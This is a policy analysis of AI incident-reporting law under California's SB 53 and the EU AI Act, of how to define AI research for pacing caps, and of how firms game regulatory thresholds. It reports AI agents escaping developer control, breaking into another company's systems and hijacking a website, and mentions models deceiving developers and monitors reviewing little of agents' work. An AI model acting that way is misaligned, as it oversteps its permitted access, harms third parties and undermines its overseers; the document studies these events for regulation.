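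The argument is weakest for a model that a company trains from scratch and keeps for its own staff. According to recital 97, the obligations for models should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others, as long as people's rights are not affected. An escaped model that takes personal data affects people's rights, so the company could not easily rely on this exception. But a recital only guides interpretation, so recital 97 cannot create a duty for an unreleased model if the articles impose none.

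California's rules on internal models are clearer. A large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including risks from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Developers must also send summaries of these risks to Cal OES, according to the agency's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries describe what a company has assessed, so they may omit an escape it did not foresee.

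The table shows how both laws would apply to four hypothetical events if every model used more than 10^26 operations and its developer sold other models in the EU.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A released model breaks into another company and causes moderate losses | No, unless the deception clause applies | Probably |
| A model kept for internal use does the same | No, unless the deception clause applies | Unclear |
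| A model kept for internal use escapes control and injures someone | Yes | Unclear |
| Thieves copy a released model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Probably, at least for companies that follow the code |

Neither law is broader in every case. California's has gaps for incidents that injure no one, and the EU's for models that have no customers. A company that discovers a near miss involving an internal model may have no clear duty to tell either government.

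### The case for narrow reporting

Cal OES has a reasonable argument that some limit on reporting is necessary. Developers test models to provoke bad behaviour, so a law that required a report each time they succeeded would produce a great many reports. As a hypothetical example, if a developer ran 100,000 test sessions a month and a model tried something forbidden in one of every thousand, a definition that covered every attempt would require 100 reports a month from that developer alone. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review every report a developer submits, so an important report could wait behind dozens of unimportant ones.

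A broad duty could also discourage testing, because a company has some reason to run fewer or easier tests if finding a problem means filing a report, answering officials' questions and perhaps facing a lawsuit. The deception clause's exception for evaluations helps avoid this. Reports may also describe security flaws that other attackers could use, although SB 53 reduces this risk by exempting the reports from the state's public records law.

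Injury and death are also fairly easy to establish. But two companies can disagree in good faith about whether an event increased the risk of a catastrophe, and a company that could face a penalty has a reason to conclude that the event did not.

Some supporters of light regulation argue instead that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. For this reason, John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. This is a good argument against detailed technical requirements, but if anything it supports broader incident reporting, because a policy of learning from evidence depends on collecting it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, defends SB 53's approach on similar grounds and concludes that California will need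 to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

The arguments for a narrow definition would also support one that covers any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to systems outside its developer's company, whether or not anyone is injured. This definition would exclude everything that stays inside a test environment, and the company that was attacked could often confirm what happened. It would have covered the Hugging Face incident, the similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, and the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI agents in May, according to Reuters. The governor's office has referred to "dozens" of recent escapes, and Cal OES could surely review that many. The definition would still miss stolen weights and models that deceive their developers without accessing outside systems, so those would need separate clauses.

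With a wider reporting duty, the public might not have learned of this case any sooner, because reports to Cal OES are confidential and OpenAI published its own account on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face revealed the breach. A wider duty would help with incidents that companies prefer not to mention. From 2027 Cal OES must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. That summary could be empty even after a year of escapes like this one, unless companies report such events voluntarily.

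### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener now argues that California should have kept his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local that it would have covered the incident "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not regard the work as finished.

SB 1047's definition of an incident supports him. It covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including through a model acting on its own without a user's request, and it gave developers 72 hours to report them. Developers would still have had to judge whether the risk had increased, but an event could have qualified without anyone being injured.

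The bill's definition of a covered model was no broader. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces the definition, which at first required more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. If the models at Hugging Face were below the compute threshold, SB 1047 would not have covered them either. Newsom objected to the bill for "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models", but later signed a law with the same compute threshold.

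SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, thinks such measures could have helped prevent incidents like this one. That is harder to judge, because the audits were to begin only in 2026 and the first might not have been finished by July. The governor's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna argued that regulation should be federal.

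### What OpenAI asked for

On 21 August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that, under the proposal, developers would have to watch for behaviour that could get around an outside party's security and expose its confidential information.

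OpenAI's proposal describes the Hugging Face incident much better than anything in the current law. Because it uses the word "could", it also applies before any damage occurs. But its wording follows that incident very closely. A model that sabotaged another company's systems without touching confidential information might fall outside it, as would one that deceived its own developer or copied itself onto a rented server.

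Monitoring is also a heavier duty than reporting. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said that OpenAI can absorb the cost, but its competitors may lack the resources to do so. OpenAI's interest in burdening its competitors is a reason to examine the monitoring requirement carefully, but it is a weaker objection to a reporting duty, which costs little for a company with nothing to report.

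### What California may change

In September, Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois called on AI companies to agree on a safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). Two weeks later, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

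The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency prepared with advice from four outside experts. The announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), came on 18 November. The main recommendations are to

- expand safety incident reporting
- set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow
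- require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment
- require verified plans for shutting models down, and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency
- give the state power to cap AI that designs its own successors

The recommendations that the governor's office lists do not include a change to the compute threshold. The threshold would matter less if baseline standards really applied to "all AI companies", but such standards would also cover thousands of firms whose products pose no serious danger. The state would still need a way to decide which firms have heavier duties, and it already uses compute for this.

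The recommendations are not law. Meanwhile, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he sued the company in November, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack. An event that SB 53 does not require companies to report can therefore still lead to a lawsuit, but the attorney general could act on this one only because the companies had made it public.

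Expanding incident reporting would probably require the legislature to amend SB 53. The act provides for a yearly review, starting by 1 January 2027, in which the Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of "critical safety incident".

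## "AI research and development" as a regulated activity

One of California's November recommendations would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act attach duties to models, to the companies that develop them and to certain incidents. A cap would apply to an activity inside the company, so legislators would have to specify what counts as AI research and development (R&D). The OECD has defined R&D for decades, but it did not write the definition to determine when a company must stop.

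### What the proposals would limit

In autumn 2026 many people in the AI industry called on companies to "pace" development, or deliberately choose how fast it goes. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that no one knew what this meant or how it would work, although several concrete proposals appeared the same month.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggested a six-month wait, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a cap on the compute companies spend on such research. The cap could be zero, or 10% of the level at the end of 2026. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed that companies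 publish, perhaps every two weeks, how they divide their compute between improving AI and everything else.

Another proposal avoids defining research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each company adopt limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only once it can monitor AI behaviour well enough. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore improve its models considerably without crossing a limit based on loss alone.

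### Recursive self-improvement

Amodei defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as using AI models to improve the next generation of AI models (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He describes it as a spectrum. At one end is using models to write code that filters training data, which companies have done for years. At the other end is what he calls "full RSI", in which a model would build its successor, and that model the next, "without any human intervention and understanding". AI cannot yet do this. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described the same extreme as one where only compute limits the pace of progress. The Decoder also reports that human review of code is already a bottleneck at the company.

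Neither the broadest nor the narrowest definition works well in law. The broadest covers every AI company's ordinary work, while a ban on full recursive self-improvement would restrict nobody until a company was about to do what the law was meant to prevent.

The waiting period partly avoids this problem by using a date that a company can easily record instead of a degree of autonomy. Somebody still has to decide when a model has "significantly greater capabilities" and which uses "enhance the capabilities" of later models, and both terms are vague. A company that made a small improvement every month might never have a significantly better model unless the law compared each version with a fixed earlier one.

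Lifland modelled the more favourable case, in which the wait applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027. In the model, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, though this estimate is highly uncertain. The delay would presumably be shorter if regulators applied the wait only to large improvements.

### How Anthropic counts AI-led research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes measuring how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. By the first measure, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February.

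IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic produced the 26% figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude evaluator rated the work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. The scale comes from the research group Epoch AI, where Ho proposed a new way to track the automation of AI research in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*.

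None of the work reached AL5, but more than 90% involved at least collaboration between people and AI. Claude led 26%, which leaves at least 64% at the level of collaboration. If the evaluator interpreted "led" slightly more broadly, much of that work could count toward the headline figure.

The share of tasks that AI leads also depends on how a company divides up its work. Suppose a laboratory has ten tasks and AI leads two of them, or 20%. If the laboratory splits one of those two into writing code, testing it and documenting it, AI leads four tasks out of twelve, or 33%, although the work is the same. Weighting tasks by working hours would avoid this, but hours are harder to measure when an agent does the work.

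A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected to measures of this kind because having AI changes what work a company does. If engineers use AI to run a hundred minor experiments they would otherwise have skipped, AI's share of the work rises even if people still make every important decision. AI's share could also be small even though the few tasks it leads turn out to matter most.

The compute figures cover a single week, 13 to 20 July, so they could easily include or miss an unusually large training run. Anthropic also warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety research's share of compute does not measure the company's effort on it.

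Full RSI would be difficult to define by the absence of human intervention. Each week Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for further checks, and people review about 50 of those with the highest priority. A company with similar arrangements could truthfully say that people intervene, even if those people saw almost none of the work.

### METR's assessment

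A share of tasks does not show whether research is getting faster. METR, one of the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, tried to measure this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

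Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

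METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times its earlier level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's contribution. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes code much faster may still have to wait for a training run.

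METR (2026) had already criticised this type of evidence in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey. It found problems with the survey's sample size, wording and answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's report did not establish this.

The autumn assessment had better evidence, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since describing what speeds up research also shows others how to do it.

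Secrecy is probably a smaller obstacle than uncertainty, because a law could give a regulator confidential access to the same evidence. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a legal duty began at a factor of two, a company and a regulator with the same data could disagree in good faith about whether it applied.

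### Dividing capabilities research from other research

Dean and Larsen would instead classify what a company does with its chips. For every job, the company would log the chip-hours, the person responsible, and the code and data or the model involved. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs, and an outside auditor would check the result. The table shows their example disclosure.

| Category | What it covers | Share of compute |
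|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Running models for users | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds training | Conversations that the company trains on, directly or after paraphrasing | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Monitors that look for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Capabilities R&D | All other R&D | 64% |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use | 7% |

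In a second example, in which the company has slowed its research, capabilities work falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%.

Because capabilities R&D covers whatever R&D is left over, research is in effect presumed to count unless the company can show that it belongs in the other category. But the text includes work with "any positive capabilities effects" in capabilities compute in one place, and exempts research if such effects are "minimal" in another, so a project with a small positive effect fits both categories.

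Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a precise definition is hard to write. They think the exact wording matters little, as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with compute that it reports as something else. That is a reasonable standard for a disclosure, but a company facing a penalty would care a lot about the wording.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set two conditions for a legal definition. Restricting the activity should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies change or redescribe their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a project, even if they disagree about how useful it is. A definition that covered everything an AI company does would meet both conditions, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it leaves compute for safety research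 and lets the public keep using the models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what AI can do. They would still rather include harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a team develops a training method that makes a model admit when it is unsure, and the method also makes its other answers more accurate. Under the "any positive effects" wording, all of the compute counts as capabilities research. If the team's main purpose decided the classification, none of it would. The first approach makes safety researchers compete for capped compute with colleagues building the next model. The second gives the company a lot of control over what counts, because it could put the same experiments in either group's plans.

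Evaluation runs are harder to classify because one test can serve two purposes. A coding test can show whether a finished model needs stronger safeguards or which of two training methods works better, and the logs could look almost identical. Dean and Larsen would record which later jobs each research job started. This would show when an evaluation led straight to a new training run, but not when a safety researcher told a colleague in conversation what the model was bad at.

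Serving customers becomes partly research when a company trains on their conversations. If a company uses 21% of its compute to serve customers and later trains on about a tenth of the conversations, Dean and Larsen would count 2% of its compute as feeding into capabilities. A main-purpose test would count none. The OECD's rule for a first-of-its-kind icebreaker, which attributes only the additional cost to R&D, would count almost none, since the company would have answered those customers anyway. If the company decided in June to train on conversations from March, it would also have to correct a disclosure it had already published.

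The last case is an engineer who uses a coding assistant to improve a training program. The assistant's work counts as capabilities compute because it serves capabilities research, but the amount is tiny. If a model with 100 billion parameters writes a million tokens of code, this takes about

2 × 10^11 × 10^6 = 2 × 10^17 operations,

or a little over eight minutes on a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Westover and Sheffield consider activities that use so little compute negligible. For a compute cap they probably are, although the code might save the company months. Under a waiting period, the same eight minutes could be illegal if the assistant ran on a new model.

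### Where the Frascati tests help

The Frascati Manual requires R&D to be planned and recorded, which would help an auditor. Its tests of novelty and uncertainty also exclude some work that no one needs to cap, such as connecting an existing model to a shop's website.

But the novelty test fails for large training runs. A company that repeats a known method with ten times as much compute could get a much more capable model, even though it may learn little that is new to its industry. The uncertainty test has a similar weakness because it excludes predictable work, which may produce the fastest progress. The definition would also normally exclude running the same evaluation every night, because that is routine testing, even if the company used the results to choose its next model.

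The Frascati definition of R&D fails most clearly for fully automated research. The OECD treats human input as inherent to creativity and says that an R&D project "requires the contribution of a researcher". If an AI system designed its successor without a human researcher, the project would not meet this condition. A law that borrowed this definition could cover research in which AI assists people but exempt full recursive self-improvement.

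Classifying work by its main purpose suits the manual, which counts a library as R&D if it mainly serves researchers. It works less well for regulation because a capability gain has the same effect whether or not anyone intended it. The rule can still help classify ordinary product work, where staff have little reason to disguise their aims unless a limit depends on those aims.

Disputed work also causes more trouble under a cap than in a survey. Suppose 17% of a company's compute clearly goes to capabilities research and another 6% is disputed. A statistics office could count half of the disputed part every year, which here gives 20%. Under a legal cap of 20%, the company breaks the law if more than half of the disputed work counts.

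### Whether anyone could administer the line

The main reason to think such a line could work is that compute leaves records. Somebody has to assign chips to each job, and the jobs that use the most are the ones an auditor most needs to see. Dean and Larsen would also have companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that they had classed as non-capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to compute. If a tenth of that compute were misclassified, the chance that at least one such project appeared among the 30 would be

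1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%.

If only 2% were misclassified, the chance would be about 45%. These figures are upper limits on what sampling alone could achieve, because they assume that a reader could recognise a misclassified project from its description.

Westover argues that the alternative, a safety case, is worse. Before deploying a model, a company would have to persuade auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. Nobody yet knows how to make that argument convincingly for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the decision would depend on unprincipled judgment and be open to favouritism. Counting chip-hours at least gives the two sides a definite quantity to disagree about.

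The best evidence against such a line comes from its supporters. Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around it. They believe further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 20%, the limit, could really be using 26%, nearly a third more than allowed. Westover and Sheffield say a perfect classification is not feasible.

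A limit on the share of compute would also weaken as companies grew. If a company's compute doubled in a year, 20% of the new total would equal 40% of the old one. Westover's cap of 10% of the end-2026 level is a fixed amount, so it avoids this, but better algorithms would still let the company achieve more with the same compute each year.

Companies could start disclosing their AI research and development before anyone resolves these cases, because they can report disputed work on a separate line and let readers decide how to count it. A legislature that wants a cap has to decide in advance what counts. A cap that uses the broad definition and sets the limit in chip-hours looks the most enforceable, but it would restrict some safety research as well as the work it was meant to slow.

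## How firms adjust to a definition

A company under a cap on capabilities research would have an incentive to classify its projects as something else. AI regulators have little experience with such incentives, but tax authorities have a lot, because many governments cut taxes for firms that do R&D, and the firms decide what to claim.

A firm's response to a definition can be hard to interpret. Suppose a law requires an audit of any software that decides on more than 1,000 job applications a year. A firm that had its software audited last year declares this year that it has nothing to audit. There are at least four possible explanations.

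| Response | What happened | What a regulator might do |
|---|---|---|
| Real change of conduct | Managers now read every application and decide for themselves | Nothing |
| Relabelling | The software works as before, but the firm calls its decisions "recommendations" | Inspect and penalise |
| Staying under the threshold | The firm stops at 990 applications | Reconsider the number |
| Honest reading of unclear words | The firm believes that software which only ranks people does not "decide" | Clarify the wording |

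The regulator receives the same declaration in every case. Firms can also combine these responses, and an honest reading of the definition often suits the firm. A manager may sincerely believe that ranking does not count as deciding, but the cost of an audit might have discouraged the manager from questioning that belief.

### How economists use bunching

Economists look for bunching, an unusual concentration of firms just on the favourable side of a threshold. Without a tax rule at 3% of sales, there would be little reason for many more firms to spend 3.1% of sales on R&D than 2.9%. They therefore fit a smooth curve to the distribution of firms far from the threshold to estimate how many would have been close to it without the rule.

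Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms just below 3% and 90 just above, but the actual counts are 40 and 150. That is 60 fewer firms than predicted just below 3% and 60 more just above, so about 60 firms probably moved because of the rule.

The method needs many firms and accurate figures. Even then, it shows that firms responded to the threshold but not how. A firm that hired an engineer and a firm that moved an office salary into its R&D account appear at the same point on the chart, so economists need other data to tell them apart.

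### China's tax cut for research

Some of the best data come from China, where firms that qualify as high-tech enterprises pay corporate income tax at 15%. The ordinary rate has been 25% since 2008. To qualify, a firm must spend a minimum share of its sales on R&D, and the share depends on the firm's size. It must also go through an audit and meet other conditions, such as having college graduates make up 30% of its workforce.

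Because the lower rate applies to all of a firm's profit, a small increase in reported R&D can save a lot of tax. Suppose a hypothetical firm has sales of 300 million yuan, a profit of 30 million and R&D of 8.4 million, or 2.8% of sales. Another 0.6 million of R&D would bring it to the 3% threshold for large firms and cut its tax by about 3 million.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. In 2011 each size group bunched at its own threshold and not at the other groups' thresholds. In 2006 and 2007, when the threshold was 5% for everyone, firms bunched only at 5%. Large foreign-owned firms already paid low tax rates before 2008 and did not bunch then, but they bunched at 3% after the reform ended that advantage. It is hard to explain all these patterns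 without the tax cut.

| Annual sales (yuan) | R&D required, as a share of sales | Estimated rise in reported R&D near the threshold, 2011 | Drop in other administrative expenses at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million | 6% | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| 50 to 200 million | 4% | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
| Over 200 million | 3% | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

Many firms did not respond. About 80% of the small firms that could have moved up to the threshold in 2011 stayed below it, and so did half of the large ones, perhaps because they could not meet the other conditions.

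The last column of the table is based on Chinese accounting, in which firms record R&D as an administrative expense, alongside office salaries, business travel and equipment. If a firm relabels an office salary as R&D, its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount. Those other expenses dropped sharply at each group's threshold. For large firms, the drop equalled about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues found no similar break in reported sales, which are harder to manipulate because the tax authority also has invoices from a firm's business partners.

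The drops do not directly measure relabelling, since firms that choose to reach the threshold differ from those that do not. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm chooses how much real R&D to do and how much to relabel, weighing the tax saving against the cost and risk. They fitted the model so that 30,000 simulated firms resembled the real large firms as closely as possible. They estimated that relabelling made up 24.2% of reported R&D on average, ranging from 4.3% for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth. But real R&D also rose, by 16.4% for the median firm that responded.

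The 24.2% is a share of all the R&D that firms reported, not of the increase. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) put relabelling at 30% of the increase. For example, if a firm's reported R&D rises from 80 to 100 and 6 of the extra 20 is relabelled, relabelling makes up 30% of the increase but only 6% of the total.

Some of the drop in administrative expenses may also be legitimate. A firm that wants the tax cut has reason to check its accounts more carefully, and may find real research it had recorded as office costs. It may also have cut its office budget to pay for research. Chen and colleagues reran the model assuming that a quarter of the drop was real, and most of their estimates barely changed. Only an inspection of individual expenses could show whether a quarter is about right.

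They also found that a threshold can encourage real R&D more cheaply than an ordinary tax credit if relabelling is common. Under a credit, every firm that does any R&D can exaggerate how much it does, so inspectors must divide their attention among all of them. A threshold lets inspectors concentrate on the firms that apply. AI laws that cover only a few developers have the same advantage, provided that the regulator can identify the developers just outside the law's scope.

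### What British inspectors found

The UK gives tax relief for R&D. Following an international standard, it defines R&D as work that seeks an advance in science or technology by resolving an uncertainty. The tax authority, HMRC, audited a random sample of 500 claims that small and medium-sized firms had made for 2020–21. Inspectors normally choose claims that look suspicious, so their usual results are a poor guide to the rest.

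About half of the claims in the sample were at least partly wrong. HMRC (2023) divided them roughly as follows:

- 25% of all claims involved no qualifying R&D, but HMRC saw no specific sign of fraud
- 19% involved some qualifying R&D, but the firm had claimed too much, again with no sign of fraud
- fewer than 10% showed signs of fraud
- 2% were genuine attempts that misread the law

These categories come closer to separating the four responses than anything in the Chinese data, but they are still rough. HMRC recorded fraud only if a caseworker had evidence that the claimant had deliberately misrepresented the facts, so some of the 44% in the first two groups may have known their claims were wrong. Others probably misunderstood the definition, which would make honest misreading much more common than 2%. A breakdown by size of claim in the same document gives different proportions, with 14%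 of claims entirely wrong and 36% partly wrong.

Errors were most common in small claims. In claims for less than £10,000 of spending, 78% of the value was wrong, compared with 13% in claims for more than £1 million. The OECD has long worried that surveys miss informal research in small firms. Tax relief creates the opposite problem, because a small firm with no research department can earn money by identifying some of its ordinary work as research.

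More than 90% of claimants used an agent, often one who kept part of the money. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) gives an illustrative case in which an agent persuades a small restaurant to claim for developing recipes. The restaurant receives £4,000, pays the agent £1,600, and a year later must repay the full £4,000 with interest. In such a case the owner may believe the claim is valid, while the agent has an incentive not to check it closely, so it is hard to say whether the firm relabelled its cooking as research or misread the law.

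The government responded mainly by asking for more information. Since August 2023, firms have had to describe their projects, name a company officer responsible for the claim and identify any agent. Before then, about half of claimants sent no extra information. HMRC also increased its R&D compliance staff from about 100 to more than 500. Claims from small and medium-sized firms fell by about 23% between 2021–22 and 2022–23. The value of claims fell most in the arts and in hospitality, where HMRC expects little R&D. Some owners with valid claims may have stopped claiming because they decided the paperwork was no longer worth the effort.

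The table gives HMRC's estimates of error and fraud across all R&D relief.

| Year | Share of relief | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% | £1.13 billion | Random audits, with a separate method for large firms |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | £1.3 billion | Same |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% (range 3.8% to 11.1%) | £493 million | Random audits, with a new method for large firms |
| 2025–26 | 5.3% | £475 million | Illustrative projection |

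The two latest figures come from the annual report that HMRC published in July 2026. Most of the improvement is probably real, since even the top of the range for 2023–24 is well below the earlier estimates. The cause is harder to identify, because the government introduced several measures at about the same time and also made the relief for small firms less generous. The country's chief public auditor still considered the remaining overpayments, together with those in Child Benefit, large enough to qualify his opinion on the accounts.

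None of these percentages is directly comparable with the Chinese estimate of 24.2%. HMRC counts every kind of mistake in every kind of claim, while the Chinese estimate covers only relabelling and comes from a model of firms facing a threshold.

Advance guidance can remedy honest misreading of a definition. Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Launches Advance Assurance Service for R&D Tax Claims* (2026) describes a pilot that began in May 2026. Small and medium-sized firms can ask in advance whether a project meets the definition of R&D, and HMRC aims to process applications within 40 days. A firm that has received an answer can no longer say that the definition was unclear.

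### French firms with 49 employees

In France, firms benefit from staying below 50 employees. A firm that reaches 50 has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and send the authorities detailed monthly reports on its labour contracts. Dismissing ten or more workers at once also becomes much more expensive.

*Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined tax data on French firms between 1995 and 2007. In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. France has a bulge just below 50 employees, a sharp drop at 50, and fewer firms above that size than the curve for smaller firms would predict. The United States has no such bulge.

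Firms also tended to stay at the limit. About 12% of firms with 49 employees still had exactly 49 the following year, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

Garicano and colleagues estimated from the shape of the distribution that the rules cost firms above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. In their main estimate, the extra cost starts at about a fifth of one worker's annual wage for a firm with 50 employees and rises by 2.3% of a wage with each further employee. The 2.3% figure depends heavily on an assumption about how quickly firms become harder to manage as they grow, and other plausible assumptions give figures from 0.7% to 5.9%.

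The paper also estimates that the rules cost France 3.4% of its GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Most of the loss comes from higher unemployment and from productive firms that stay too small. These estimates rely on more assumptions than the evidence for the bulge, which is visible in a chart of the data.

Some firms that report 49 employees may have more. The spike at 49 is smaller in payroll records than in tax records, and smaller still when the payroll data measure full-time equivalents. Some firms could be undercounting in their tax returns, but the two sources also count workers at different times, and the payroll data leave out many short jobs. Productivity figures suggest that many firms really do limit their growth. Firms just below the threshold are more productive than their size would predict, as one would expect if some of them would have grown without the threshold.

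### New York City's hiring law

The closest equivalent in AI law is probably New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. It covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people for jobs or promotions, but only if the software substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results and notified candidates.

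The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75 (30 ÷ 40). The law does not require an employer to do anything about a low ratio, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

The city's rules interpret "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software but have different duties if one gives more weight to interviews. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that legislators changed the law's scope late in drafting.

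Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test. An employer that decides its tool is not covered has nothing to file. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a provider that uses Article 6(3) to classify its system as low-risk has to document its reasoning and register the system.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor quoted by SHRM, called the law "absolutely toothless", though she blamed the low numbers on the discretion it gives employers.

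A missing audit report does not show whether an employer broke the law. Of the 373 employers (95%) without a published audit, some may use no such software, others may use it but let managers decide, and others may be violating the law. If 30 of the 391 employers had covered tools, the 18 audits would mean that 60% complied. If 300 did, the rate would be 6%. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this ambiguity.

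Counts of published audits have the same limitation, because nobody knows how many there should be. *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study of the audit system, found 19 audits in the law's first six months. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 separate audits.

Published audits can also be hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should test the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. An employer whose tool is covered therefore still has considerable freedom to decide what the public learns.

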